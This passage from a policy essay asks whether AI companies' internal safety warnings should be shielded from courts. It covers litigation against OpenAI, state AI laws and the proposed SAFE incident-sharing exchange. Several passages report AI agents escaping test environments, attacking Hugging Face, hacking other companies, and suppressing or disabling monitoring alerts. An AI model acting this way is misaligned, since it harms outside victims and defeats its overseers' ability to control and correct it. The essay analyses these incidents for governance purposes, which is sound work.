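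In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled seven to four for the commission. It held that information a company provides voluntarily is exempt from disclosure if it is "of a kind that would customarily not be released to the public". The institute had argued that plant staff would be less candid if their comments became public. The campaigners replied that the commission could order the industry to hand over the reports, but the court found nothing in the Act that required the commission to do so. Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who wrote the dissent, would have kept the older test, which required the government to show that release would harm its ability to obtain information or a company's competitive position.

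This arrangement has an advantage over a privilege that shuts out everyone, because a nuclear engineer's account reaches other plants with the same valve and a regulator that can order a repair. The regulator has inspectors at the plants, so it doesn't have to trust the reports completely. A company without such a regulator has no equivalent substitute for public scrutiny. Even where there is a regulator, outsiders can't check whether it ignored a warning, as the FAA did with the controllers' proposals in Washington.

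The case also helps the carmaker less than it might seem to, because it concerned a public records request and did not create a privilege. A worker injured at one of the plants could still have asked a court for the institute's report.

### A toy model of the trade-off

A toy model with invented numbers can show what the disagreement depends on. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a product has a real hazard, which will cause $50 million of public harm unless the firm repairs it. If the harm happens, the firm pays $10 million in liability, plus another $30 million if a record shows that someone had warned it. Assume for now that the firm finds hazards only if its engineers write them down.

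If the firm bans written warnings, it has a 10% chance of paying $10 million, so it expects to pay $1 million. If it allows them, courts can read them, but suppose the firm also repairs 80% of the real hazards. It then has a 2% chance of paying $40 million and expects to pay $0.8 million, so it will allow written warnings. A firm that would repair only 50% of the hazards has a 5% chance of paying $40 million and expects to pay $2 million, so it will ban them.

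If the warnings are privileged, neither firm has to fear the extra $30 million, so both allow written warnings. Under the model's assumptions, without this threat the careful firm also repairs only half of its hazards.

| Rule and firm | Written warnings? | Firm's expected liability | Expected public harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts can read warnings, careful firm | Yes, and it repairs 80% | $0.8 million | $1 million |
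| Courts can read warnings, careless firm | No | $1 million | $5 million |
| Warnings are privileged, either firm | Yes, and it repairs 50% | $0.5 million | $2.5 million |

The better rule depends on the share of firms that are careful, which nobody knows. If that share is *p*, average harm without a privilege is *p* × $1 million + (1 − *p*) × $5 million. This is less than $2.5 million when *p* is above 62.5%.

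Both kinds of firm pay least under the privilege, so companies would have reason to lobby for it whether or not it made anyone safer. Legislators can therefore learn very little about its effect on safety from the companies' support.

The model leaves out the cost of repairs. The careful firm saves only $0.2 million by allowing discoverable warnings, and it makes a repair 8% of the time, so it does better by banning written warnings if each repair costs more than $2.5 million. At $5 million a repair, both firms ban written warnings unless they are privileged. The privilege then cuts expected harm from $5 million to $2.5 million, for an average of $0.25 million in repairs.

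The model also includes the harm but leaves out who bears it. A victim whose lawyers can't get the warning collects $10 million instead of $40 million, even if the privilege makes such accidents rarer.

Firms also learn of hazards that nobody writes down, as when an engineer mentions the brakes over lunch. If firms that banned written warnings still repaired 10% of hazards, the bans would do less harm, and allowing discovery would be the better rule once at least 57% of firms were careful. But if they repaired 30%, a ban would cost a firm only $0.7 million, and even careful firms would adopt one. Expected harm would then be $3.5 million without a privilege and $2.5 million with one, if privileged warnings still led firms to repair half of the hazards.

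## What have AI companies had to disclose so far?

Unlike the firms in the toy model, AI companies don't know in advance whether a court can read their engineers' warnings. They are finding out mostly through lawsuits that have little to do with injuries. Internal records from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have come up in disputes over copyright, the company's corporate structure and a cyberattack.

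### Slack messages about model safety

Authors and newspapers are suing OpenAI in a New York federal court for training its models on their work without permission. OpenAI withheld some emails, Slack messages and a spreadsheet as attorney-client communications. In October 2025 the court ruled on them almost passage by passage, according to Favro in *Lessons from the OpenAI Litigation on Safeguarding Privileged Information*.

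| Record | What OpenAI had to disclose | What it could withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Emails about training ChatGPT models | A general question between employees who weren't lawyers | A passage that repeated earlier legal advice |
| Slack messages about technical risks, model safety and training | Most of the employees' discussion | Two passages that recorded lawyers' earlier advice |
| A Slack channel that the general counsel had set up for legal advice | Messages that neither sought nor gave legal advice | Messages that did |
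| A spreadsheet of prompts and the model's answers | All of it | Nothing |

In some of the messages about model safety and training, employees considered ignoring legal advice. OpenAI had to disclose these messages because the employees never said what the advice was. If they had quoted the advice, OpenAI could probably have withheld at least the quotation.

Suppose a researcher at an AI company sends her manager this message and copies a lawyer: "The agent got out of the test environment in three runs out of forty. We should stop until we know how. Do we have to report this to the state?" Under the October ruling, the company could probably black out the last sentence but would have to hand over the first two, which record her dissent. Posting the message in a channel reserved for lawyers wouldn't change this, since the court reviewed the messages in OpenAI's channel individually.

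Favro recommends labeling privileged documents as privileged and adding a sentence about their legal purpose. That might help the company protect the researcher's question, but "we should stop" isn't a request for legal advice, even with a label. Favro also warns that labeling ordinary messages this way invites closer scrutiny from judges.

### Red-team tests directed by lawyers

A company might get more protection by having lawyers direct its red-teaming from the start. Red-teamers deliberately try to make an AI system misbehave, for example by tricking it into giving illegal advice. Good red-teaming produces a long record of what the testers tried, what went wrong and what they recommended. Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke acknowledge in *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems* that the risk of a lawsuit gives companies a reason not to keep such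 a record.

They suggest two separate sets of tests. One team checks how well the product works, and its results are open to discovery. A second team, preferably hired by outside lawyers, looks for legal risks so that the lawyers can advise on them. The proposal is modeled on litigation over a data breach at the retailer Target, which ran one investigation for business purposes and another for its lawyers. The court protected the lawyers' investigation from discovery.

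A company's claim to privilege is strongest when a test answers a legal question. If lawyers want to know whether a hiring tool discriminates against women, they need the results to advise on discrimination law. Privilege is harder to claim for a test of whether an agent can escape its test environment, because the company needs to know that regardless of the law. But if legislators regulate that risk, the same test also serves a legal purpose. Safety laws could therefore make some safety tests easier to withhold from an injured person, unless the laws also require the company to keep or report the results.

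Eichen and colleagues wrote before the October 2025 ruling, when no court had directly decided whether red-teaming could be privileged. The dispute over OpenAI's spreadsheet came close to testing their theory. According to OpenAI, employees and lawyers had written the spreadsheet's prompts after an in-house lawyer told them to work together on copyright compliance. The court still refused to protect it because it had no confidentiality marking and no comments from lawyers, and two entries suggesting that someone contact in-house counsel weren't enough. A company that documented the legal purpose more carefully might still succeed in claiming privilege for its red-teaming.

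The precautions that protect privilege can make a product less safe. Eichen and colleagues advise companies to share results only with employees who need them, generally those dealing with the legal risk, and to tell those employees not to pass the results on. A researcher who could fix a fault, or who has seen a similar one in another model, might never hear about it. Eichen and colleagues also say the safest way to preserve privilege is to give regulators and the public nothing, or only a high-level account, because disclosing part of a report can waive privilege over related documents. Investigators of cyberattacks complained of a similar problem.

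As in *Upjohn*, the facts themselves would stay open to discovery, even those that an employee had learned only from the privileged report.

### Why did OpenAI delete the books?

The longest privilege dispute in the copyright case concerned two datasets that no longer existed when the authors sued. In 2018 an OpenAI employee downloaded pirated books from the website Library Genesis. OpenAI made two datasets from the books, used them to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and deleted the datasets in mid-2022. The authors wanted to know why OpenAI deleted them, because proof that a company knowingly infringed copyright can raise damages to as much as $150,000 per work.

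OpenAI changed its explanation for deleting the datasets several times. In 2024 its lawyers wrote that it had deleted them "due to their non-use". In January 2025 one of its in-house lawyers testified that legal counsel had been involved in the decision, and OpenAI's counsel stopped him from saying more. That June the company tried to withdraw its earlier explanation, and in July it told the authors that it did not believe there were any non-privileged reasons for the deletion.

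Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ruled in November 2025 that OpenAI had waived privilege over messages between its lawyers and staff, and ordered the company to hand them over. She called the messages "likely probative of willfulness", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025). She also ordered OpenAI's in-house lawyers to give depositions, according to the law firm Sterne Kessler.

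OpenAI appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein. At a hearing in January, he told the company that its changes of position were "not a good look" (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge*, 2026), but three weeks later he overturned Wang's order. Stein (2026) reasoned in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* that mentioning "non-use" could not waive the privilege because it revealed nothing a lawyer had said. He also held that OpenAI could deny it had knowingly broken the law without revealing its legal advice, because the authors suing it had to prove that it had.

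OpenAI promised not to argue that it had believed in good faith that its conduct was legal, and Stein warned that it could lose the privilege if it offered employees' testimony that they had believed this. Whitford (2026), in *OpenAI privilege order precludes difficult defense calculus for AI companies*, called the decision reassuring for companies that want to keep legal advice secret while reducing their risk of maximum damages.

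Both judges refused to apply the crime-fraud exception. The authors needed to show probable cause, the standard that Judge Williams applied to Meta. Wang concluded that OpenAI's discussions about deletion had not helped to commit the alleged piracy, because they came after it. OpenAI had also recovered copies of the datasets and given them to the authors, although the authors say these are incomplete. Magistrate Judge Kang had similarly counted surviving copies in Meta's favor.

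If a lawyer advised an AI company to delete the results of an alarming safety test, Stein's reasoning could keep that advice secret, but the company would find it harder to hide that the test had existed. OpenAI's witness had to identify who took part in the decision to delete the books and when they made it, and Stein said OpenAI's lawyer was wrong to stop the witness from answering a question about unprivileged facts. An injured person could use such facts to suggest that the company had something to hide, though perhaps not to find out what the test had shown.

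### Sutskever's memo to the board

The best-known record of dissent inside an AI company came out in co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its original nonprofit structure. In autumn 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote a 52-page memo to the independent members of the board at their request. He accused the chief executive, Sam Altman, of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. The board fired Altman that November and reinstated him within days.

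Musk's lawyers questioned Sutskever about the memo under oath in October 2025, and the transcript soon became public. Sutskever said he had sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, though this did not keep it out of the case. He hadn't sent it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. He was evidently more worried about Altman and leaks than about a future lawsuit, so a privilege against discovery would not have addressed his main concerns.

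The memo was mainly about Altman's honesty, not the release of a particular product. It still bears on safety, because directors who can't trust what the chief executive tells them will struggle to supervise the company. Musk's lawyers used the memo to attack Altman's credibility, but their questions also exposed weaknesses in it. Sutskever testified that most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and that he had not checked some of the claims with the people involved. A privilege would have hidden from the public both the accusation and the evidence that some of it was second-hand.

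The trial took place in spring 2026 before Judge Gonzalez Rogers, who later let jurors see the Instagram chat. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted that finding. The verdict therefore doesn't show whether jurors believed Sutskever's accusations or gave them any weight.

### California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled the public about its safeguards and that its testing is a public nuisance. As of early December, no court had tested these allegations.

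The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the Hugging Face hack was foreseeable and resulted from a culture that put growth ahead of safety. The complaint relies partly on OpenAI's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which span almost a decade and help the state argue that the company knew the danger. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state also cites two more recent disclosures. In October OpenAI reported that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and a month later it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

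The complaint also quotes current and former employees, who had warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". This was a general warning about rapid progress in AI, so it helps the state explain why the case matters but doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI knew about the particular weaknesses that let the agents out. An internal email from June describing those weaknesses would be much stronger evidence. The employees' warning was already public, so protecting internal records from discovery would not have kept it out of the complaint.

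Other plaintiffs have used AI companies' words in the same way. When Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, the state's attorney general said that the company had "ignored internal and external safety warnings", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). In November four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Their complaint, Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as putting the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. It also quotes a document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, in which Anthropic said that insurers might not be able to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Securities law requires companies to tell investors about serious risks, so Anthropic had little choice about making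 that kind of statement.

These lawsuits support the argument about a chilling effect, because they give company lawyers a new reason to discourage frank research reports and open letters. But they are evidence only of the incentive, since nobody has yet identified a warning that an AI company withheld because of them. OpenAI also cites its openness in its own defence. Its spokesman, quoted in Smalley (2026), *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, said that the company had published a technical report and an independent report, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. He added that the lawsuit singles out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

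### The incidents that California could not examine

The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state says the company had publicly disclosed only 27. If both figures are right and count the same kind of event, more than 50 incidents remain undisclosed to the public. Some may have been trivial, such as an agent briefly opening a website it shouldn't have, but outsiders can't tell from a total.

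Bonta's office had the legal power to demand more, and it served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general and will continue to do so. The lawsuit came seven weeks after that subpoena, which isn't long for a large company to search its records and argue over which ones it must produce. Some of the redactions may also have a good legal basis, such as attorney-client privilege.

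Even if OpenAI behaved reasonably, the dispute shows a weakness in relying on subpoenas. The company knew which incidents had happened and decided what to hand over first, while the state had to guess what was missing. A duty to report each incident as it happens would reduce this problem, and California already has one for some serious incidents. The lawsuit also gives the state stronger tools, since it can now use discovery to ask for a full list, question the people who ran the tests and have a judge rule on the redactions.

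The financial penalties may matter less to OpenAI than the disclosure. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court treated 80 incidents as 80 violations by both, the total would be $400,000, a tiny sum for OpenAI. The total could be much larger if the court counted each misled customer as a separate violation, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

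In September, with the copyright and Florida cases already under way, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary plan for tracking and disclosing cases in which its models behave in unintended ways, along with six reports. It was also introducing a new process for staff to report safety issues internally, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). This is some evidence against the fear that litigation will stop companies from recording problems, although OpenAI was under heavy public pressure by then and the process may not make reports any franker. California can still ask for a report that a researcher files through this process about how an agent escaped.

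## What do AI laws and reporting proposals protect?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, probably would not require the company to tell the state that the researcher's AI agent got out of its test environment in three of forty runs. The law requires companies to report only a few kinds of event. It also protects some employees who warn of danger, but it doesn't stop a court from obtaining their warnings, and neither do the comparable laws in New York, Illinois and the European Union.

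### Four questions about four laws

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to companies that train frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use almost the same definitions. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the legislation tracker BillTrack50 lists the same date for SB 315. The EU's AI Act is much broader, but part of it covers the most capable general-purpose models.

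| Question | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What must a company report? | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days | Critical safety incidents, within 72 hours | Critical safety incidents, within 72 hours | Serious incidents, without undue delay |
| Who may see the report? | The state's emergency office and other government bodies, but not the public | An office in the financial regulator and other government bodies, but not the public | The emergency agency, the attorney general and other government bodies, but not the public | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, which must protect confidential information |
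| Can an injured person get it in a civil suit? | The law has no rule on this, so ordinary discovery applies | Same as California | Same as California | The Act has no rule on this, so it depends on other European and national law |
| What protects an employee who speaks up? | A ban on retaliation, a right to sue and an anonymous internal channel | Nothing in the Act, but a general state law applies | A ban on retaliation and an anonymous internal channel | The EU's Whistleblower Directive and an anonymous reporting tool |

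If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the company to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The states count four kinds of event as a critical safety incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and a person is hurt or dies.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
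- The developer loses control of a model, and a person is hurt or dies.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in doing so makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model doing certain things, such as helping to make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

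Only the last kind of incident can include a near miss. The researcher's agent hurt nobody, so her company would have to report the escapes only if the agent had used deception and made a catastrophe more likely. Even then, the company would not have to report them if the test was meant to provoke such behaviour.

California officials said that a much larger event, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, also did not meet the reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. The EU's AI Act sets no minimum number of victims for a serious incident, and it includes serious harm to property. But Kara points out that the EU doesn't require an independent investigation or require developers to routinely share lessons with competitors.

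*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### Hidden from the public but not from a court

SB 53 exempts incident reports sent to California's emergency office from the state's public records law, so a journalist who asks the office for one will probably not get it. But a person injured in an incident could sue the company and ask for the company's own copy of the report, which the exemption doesn't cover.

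Legislators who want to keep reports out of court normally have to write a rule to do it. Congress wrote one for hospitals in 2005 and another in a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. The AI laws in California, New York and Illinois contain no such rule, and each preserves people's existing rights and remedies. Nobody can sue a company simply for breaking New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* or the Illinois law, but an injured person can still sue for negligence and use discovery to prove it.

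California's legislators justified secrecy on the ground that releasing a report could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. They did not argue, as hospitals usually do, that people write more frankly when nobody else can read the result. A protective order can deal with the danger of publication, so the legislators' reason doesn't require a privilege.

A company might argue that a court should protect a risk assessment that the state forced it to write, since the Ninth Circuit left that possibility open in *Dowling*. That argument would be difficult to win. In Kentucky, Marietta Jones could obtain the report on her fall because of the state's requirement to track incidents.

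European courts may soon order more disclosure. New EU product liability rules, which cover software, apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Once an injured person shows that a claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

The official incident report might not help an injured person's lawyers much. According to the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), the state's form only has to cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. A company can complete it without mentioning that an employee had warned about the danger, though that warning would be far more useful to the lawyers.

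The new laws also make such warnings more useful to the state as evidence. In New York and Illinois, the 72-hour reporting period can start as soon as the company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. If a researcher's message supplied those facts on Monday and the company reported on Friday, the state could use the message to show that the report was late. The three states also forbid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. A company that had just received a detailed warning would struggle to use that defence.

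A new privilege that also kept the warning from regulators would make these duties harder for the attorney general to enforce. But the duties give a company's lawyers another reason to prefer that nobody writes the warning.

### Protection for the person who warns

SB 53 protects the researcher more than it protects her message. Its whistleblower section covers her if her job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. She must reasonably believe either that the company has broken the law's safety rules or that a catastrophic risk creates a "specific and substantial danger" to the public. The section then protects her if she tells her manager, a colleague with authority to investigate, the state attorney general or a federal authority, but not if she tells a journalist.

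If the company fires her for the warning, she can sue. She has to show that the warning was more likely than not a contributing factor in her firing. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have fired her anyway. She can also ask for a quick court order to stop the retaliation, and the judge must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues. Her message would be important evidence in her lawsuit, so any privilege for dissent records would need an exception like the one Congress gave hospital staff.

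Many safety warnings don't qualify for this protection. Three escapes in forty runs might not give the researcher good reason to fear a disaster on the scale the law requires. An employee who warns that a chatbot is encouraging individual users to harm themselves describes a serious danger, but not one the law defines as catastrophic. That employee would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of lawbreaking.

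SB 53 also requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to run an anonymous internal channel for the employees it covers. It works as follows:

1. The employee reports the danger or violation in good faith, without giving her name.
2. The company sends her an update every month on its investigation and on what it has done in response.
3. At least once a quarter, the company shares the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. It leaves out any officer or director whom the employee has accused.

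The monthly updates require something like the two-way messaging that many hotlines use, and the details of a report may still reveal who wrote it.

The quarterly reports to directors may have a greater effect in court. Once directors have read a warning, the company can hardly deny that it knew about the danger, and the monthly updates record how it responded. SB 53 requires companies to create records that many of their lawyers would rather not have, and it doesn't protect those records from discovery. This could push directors to act, as the 6D effect predicts, but it could also lead companies to make their updates as short and vague as the law allows.

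The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copies California's ban on retaliation and its anonymous channel, but leaves out California's rules on proof, legal fees and emergency orders. It creates no private right to sue, and retaliation isn't on its list of violations that carry a fine. An employee who lost her job would probably have to use the state's separate Whistleblower Act.

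SB 315 also seems to contain a drafting mistake. It exempts from public records requests any employee report "made under Section 30", but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. Section 30 only preserves duties and rights under other laws. A journalist could therefore argue that employees' reports to the state are open to the public, although another exemption might apply.

The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but New York's general whistleblower law already protects employees who tell a supervisor or a public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the employer has broken no law. The danger doesn't have to threaten more than 50 people, so the law may protect some warnings that SB 53 doesn't.

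The EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors and former staff as well as employees. It can protect someone who goes to the press, for example if the authorities did not act on their report. The directive covers reports of lawbreaking rather than of danger alone. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring a warning could be a breach.

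The AI Office, which enforces those rules, opened an online whistleblower tool in November 2025. Whistleblowers can report in any official EU language without giving their names, then use a secure inbox to answer questions and follow progress. For the first eight months, they had to rely mainly on anonymity because the directive did not yet cover the AI Act. The directive now protects them even if their employer identifies them.

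### The federal whistleblower bill

Staff at American AI companies have no equivalent national protection. Demand for it grew after May 2024, when the press reported that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, under threat of losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the agreements. In 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and six other senators from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, and two representatives introduced a matching bill in the House.

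The bill would protect employees who tell the government or their own company about a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. It would also cover reports of weaknesses that could let a foreign government steal a model. No contract could waive these rights. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) supports the bill but notes that it would probably not protect disclosures to the media or fears about highly speculative harms. The second limit could exclude some early dissent, since an engineer often notices a problem before she can show how it would hurt anyone.

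Bullock and Arnold give the example of a company whose evaluation finds that a new model can carry out cyberattacks costing tens of millions of dollars and crippling critical infrastructure. The company adds weak safeguards, misdescribes the results in public and releases the model anyway. Bullock and Arnold doubted that an employee who told the government would have any protection under the law as it stood in 2025. SB 53 has since improved her position in California, but tens of millions of dollars in damage is far below its $1 billion threshold. She would need to argue that the attacks could also injure more than 50 people, or that the company had broken a law. The federal bill would make her case much simpler.

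Congress had not passed the bill when Bullock and Arnold wrote. Unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Even if it passed, it would protect employees from their employers but would not limit what courts can read.

Congress could decide whether federal and state courts may obtain incident reports. A state can't settle that alone, because federal courts that hear federal claims don't have to follow state privileges. Congress could do this as part of a national standard, and OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* calls for one that includes serious incident reports and independent audits. All three states let a company meet their reporting duties by following a federal standard that is at least as strict, once the state has approved it.

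### SAFE, a system run by industry

In August 2026, two weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack on it, a group of technology companies proposed that the industry collect incident reports itself through a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. The proposal came from the Open Secure AI Alliance, then a week old, and the Linux Foundation published it as a draft for comment, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Red Hat and Hugging Face led the drafting.

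Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* describes a draft under which members would have to report certain incidents, including cases in which an AI system gets into someone else's computers without permission, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. Members would also report certain near misses. A company would still have to report an incident if its agent had mistaken a real system for a simulation, because the draft states that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable".

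SAFE would therefore have covered the Hugging Face attack, which California's law did not. The draft sets these deadlines:

| Deadline | What the member does | What an injured party could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notifies the affected organisation | Keep the notice as evidence |
| 72 hours | Tells customers if their data may credibly have been exposed | Keep the notice as evidence |
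| Four business days | Sends SAFE a confidential report | Request the member's copy in discovery |
| 30 days | Publishes preliminary findings, where appropriate | Read them without suing |
| 90 days | Gives an update on repairs | Follow up the details, though Rule 407 would bar using the repairs to prove negligence |

Cybersecurity Dive adds that security, legal and investigative constraints could limit what a member publishes after 30 days.

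The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes a neutral body modeled on NASA's aviation reporting system. The body would look for repeated failures and turn them into practical advice, such as tests and detection rules that other companies could reuse. It would focus on learning rather than on blame or enforcement. No single company would control it, and government agencies could attend as observers but would have no control over it.

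However, SAFE would copy only part of NASA's system. NASA can promise pilots some protection because the FAA has agreed not to use most of their reports against them. No regulator has made such an agreement with SAFE, and its sponsors say members' existing legal duties would continue. Even if SAFE declined to punish a member, it could not stop California from investigating or Hugging Face from suing.

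Axios reports that the draft contains no formal safe harbour for companies that disclose damaging details. TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity*, an unsigned commentary, quotes the draft's line that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". It argues that a plaintiff's lawyer can request in discovery whatever a company preserves for SAFE. The records members would have to preserve include the agent's instructions, a trace of its actions, and the permissions and credentials it used.

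This objection is weaker for automatic logs than for reports written by employees. Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, compares the software that runs an agent to a flight recorder. Like a cockpit recorder, an automatic log records the same information whether or not it might be disclosed. A company could decide to log less, but SAFE's rules on preserving evidence would limit that. A lawyer could, however, edit the report that employees write within four business days as heavily as lawyers already edit reports on cyberattacks.

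SAFE's supporters reply that security companies already share information about threats and will do the same here. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios, "There's been very little pushback." But most of what these companies have long shared concerns attacks by somebody else. A company admits little when it warns others about a hacker's methods, whereas under SAFE it would be reporting that its own agent had broken into another company. In 2015 Congress also protected companies from lawsuits for sharing information about cyber threats, so the existing sharing did not depend on goodwill alone.

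The alliance's missing members are another reason for doubt. Cybersecurity Dive reported in August that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belonged, although models from both had escaped tests and hacked other companies. Hugging Face, which helped draft SAFE, was one of the victims. Companies that expect to receive warnings have more to gain from SAFE than those that expect to report their own incidents. In early September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments, not a working system.

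### Earlier designs

Before the laws and SAFE existed, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) recommended a system in which organisations would have to report some incidents and could volunteer others, and members of the public could file their own reports. CSET thought each kind of reporting was inadequate by itself. It found that voluntary reporting in healthcare had missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare. It also wanted an independent agency to investigate the most significant AI incidents. Its main recommendations do not address what courts may see.

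In *Message Incoming*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) preferred a voluntary national reporting hub. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that sets technical standards and doesn't punish companies, would probably run it for an estimated $10 million to $25 million a year. People filing reports could choose to reveal their identity only to the hub's staff. Companies that let the hub share redacted versions of their reports would get fuller access to everyone else's. This gives companies a reason to report without granting them immunity, though the benefit may look small beside the cost of a lawsuit. The proposal says agencies should take steps to avoid punishing organisations that come forward, but doesn't specify what those steps are.

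*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) offers a third set of proposals. California's governor commissioned it after he vetoed a stricter AI bill in 2024. It recommended whistleblower protection, reporting of harmful events, and safe harbours for outsiders who test AI models. SB 53 includes versions of the first two but no safe harbour. A safe harbour of this kind would protect an independent researcher who finds a fault, but not a company that reports its own fault or an employee who objects to a release.

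Kara's brief for GovAI comes closest to offering companies something in return for candour. He recommends that governments require reports of near misses, including those during training, testing and internal use, and commission independent investigations of the serious ones. He also recommends that they pilot safe harbours to encourage early, frank reports. If a pilot protected some companies or some kinds of incident first and compared the results, it could provide some of the evidence that medicine and aviation never produced.

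None of these proposals would make dissent records privileged. The whistleblower rules in California, Illinois and the federal bill protect employees who object internally, while most of the reporting systems cover events. If the researcher opposes the release of a model that has passed every test, she has no incident to report to SAFE. Anthropic has proposed that AI developers describe how employees can raise concerns and how they are protected from retaliation, which would also help employees without shielding the records of their dissent.

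Of these systems, the hub that Croxton and colleagues propose would be the most useful to a dissenter. It would accept reports of hazards, including dangerous capabilities, before any harm occurs, and it would keep her name from her employer. But if she had already sent the same warning to her manager, an injured person's lawyers could still obtain the copy on the company's server.

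## What rule could protect candour without hiding facts?

None of the new AI laws stops a court from reading an employee's warning. A legislature that wanted employees to write more warnings could keep the warnings from everyone outside the company, let only some outsiders read them, or leave them open to courts and protect the employees who write them.

### Five designs for one email

The table applies five possible rules to the engineer's email about the brakes.

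| Design | Who could read the email | What the jury would hear |
|---|---|---|
| Full privilege | The company, and anyone it chose to show | What the engineer saw in her tests, but not that she warned her manager |
| Qualified privilege | A judge in private, then the cyclist's lawyers if they needed it enough | The email, if the judge released it |
| Use restriction | The cyclist's lawyers | Usually nothing from the email, unless a witness contradicted it |
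| Confidential reporting to a regulator | The regulator, if she reported there too, and the cyclist's lawyers | The email |
| Protection for the dissenter only | The cyclist's lawyers | The email |

A full privilege has to cover conversations too. Otherwise the cyclist's lawyers could ask the engineer under oath whether she had warned her manager, and her answer would reveal most of what the email says. The 2005 hospital law covers both oral and written statements, as Milch (2021) notes in *What's Good for Litigation Isn't Necessarily Good for Cybersecurity*. A full privilege gives the company the most certainty, but it could be unfair to the engineer, because the jury would learn that she had seen the late braking and might assume that she had told no one.

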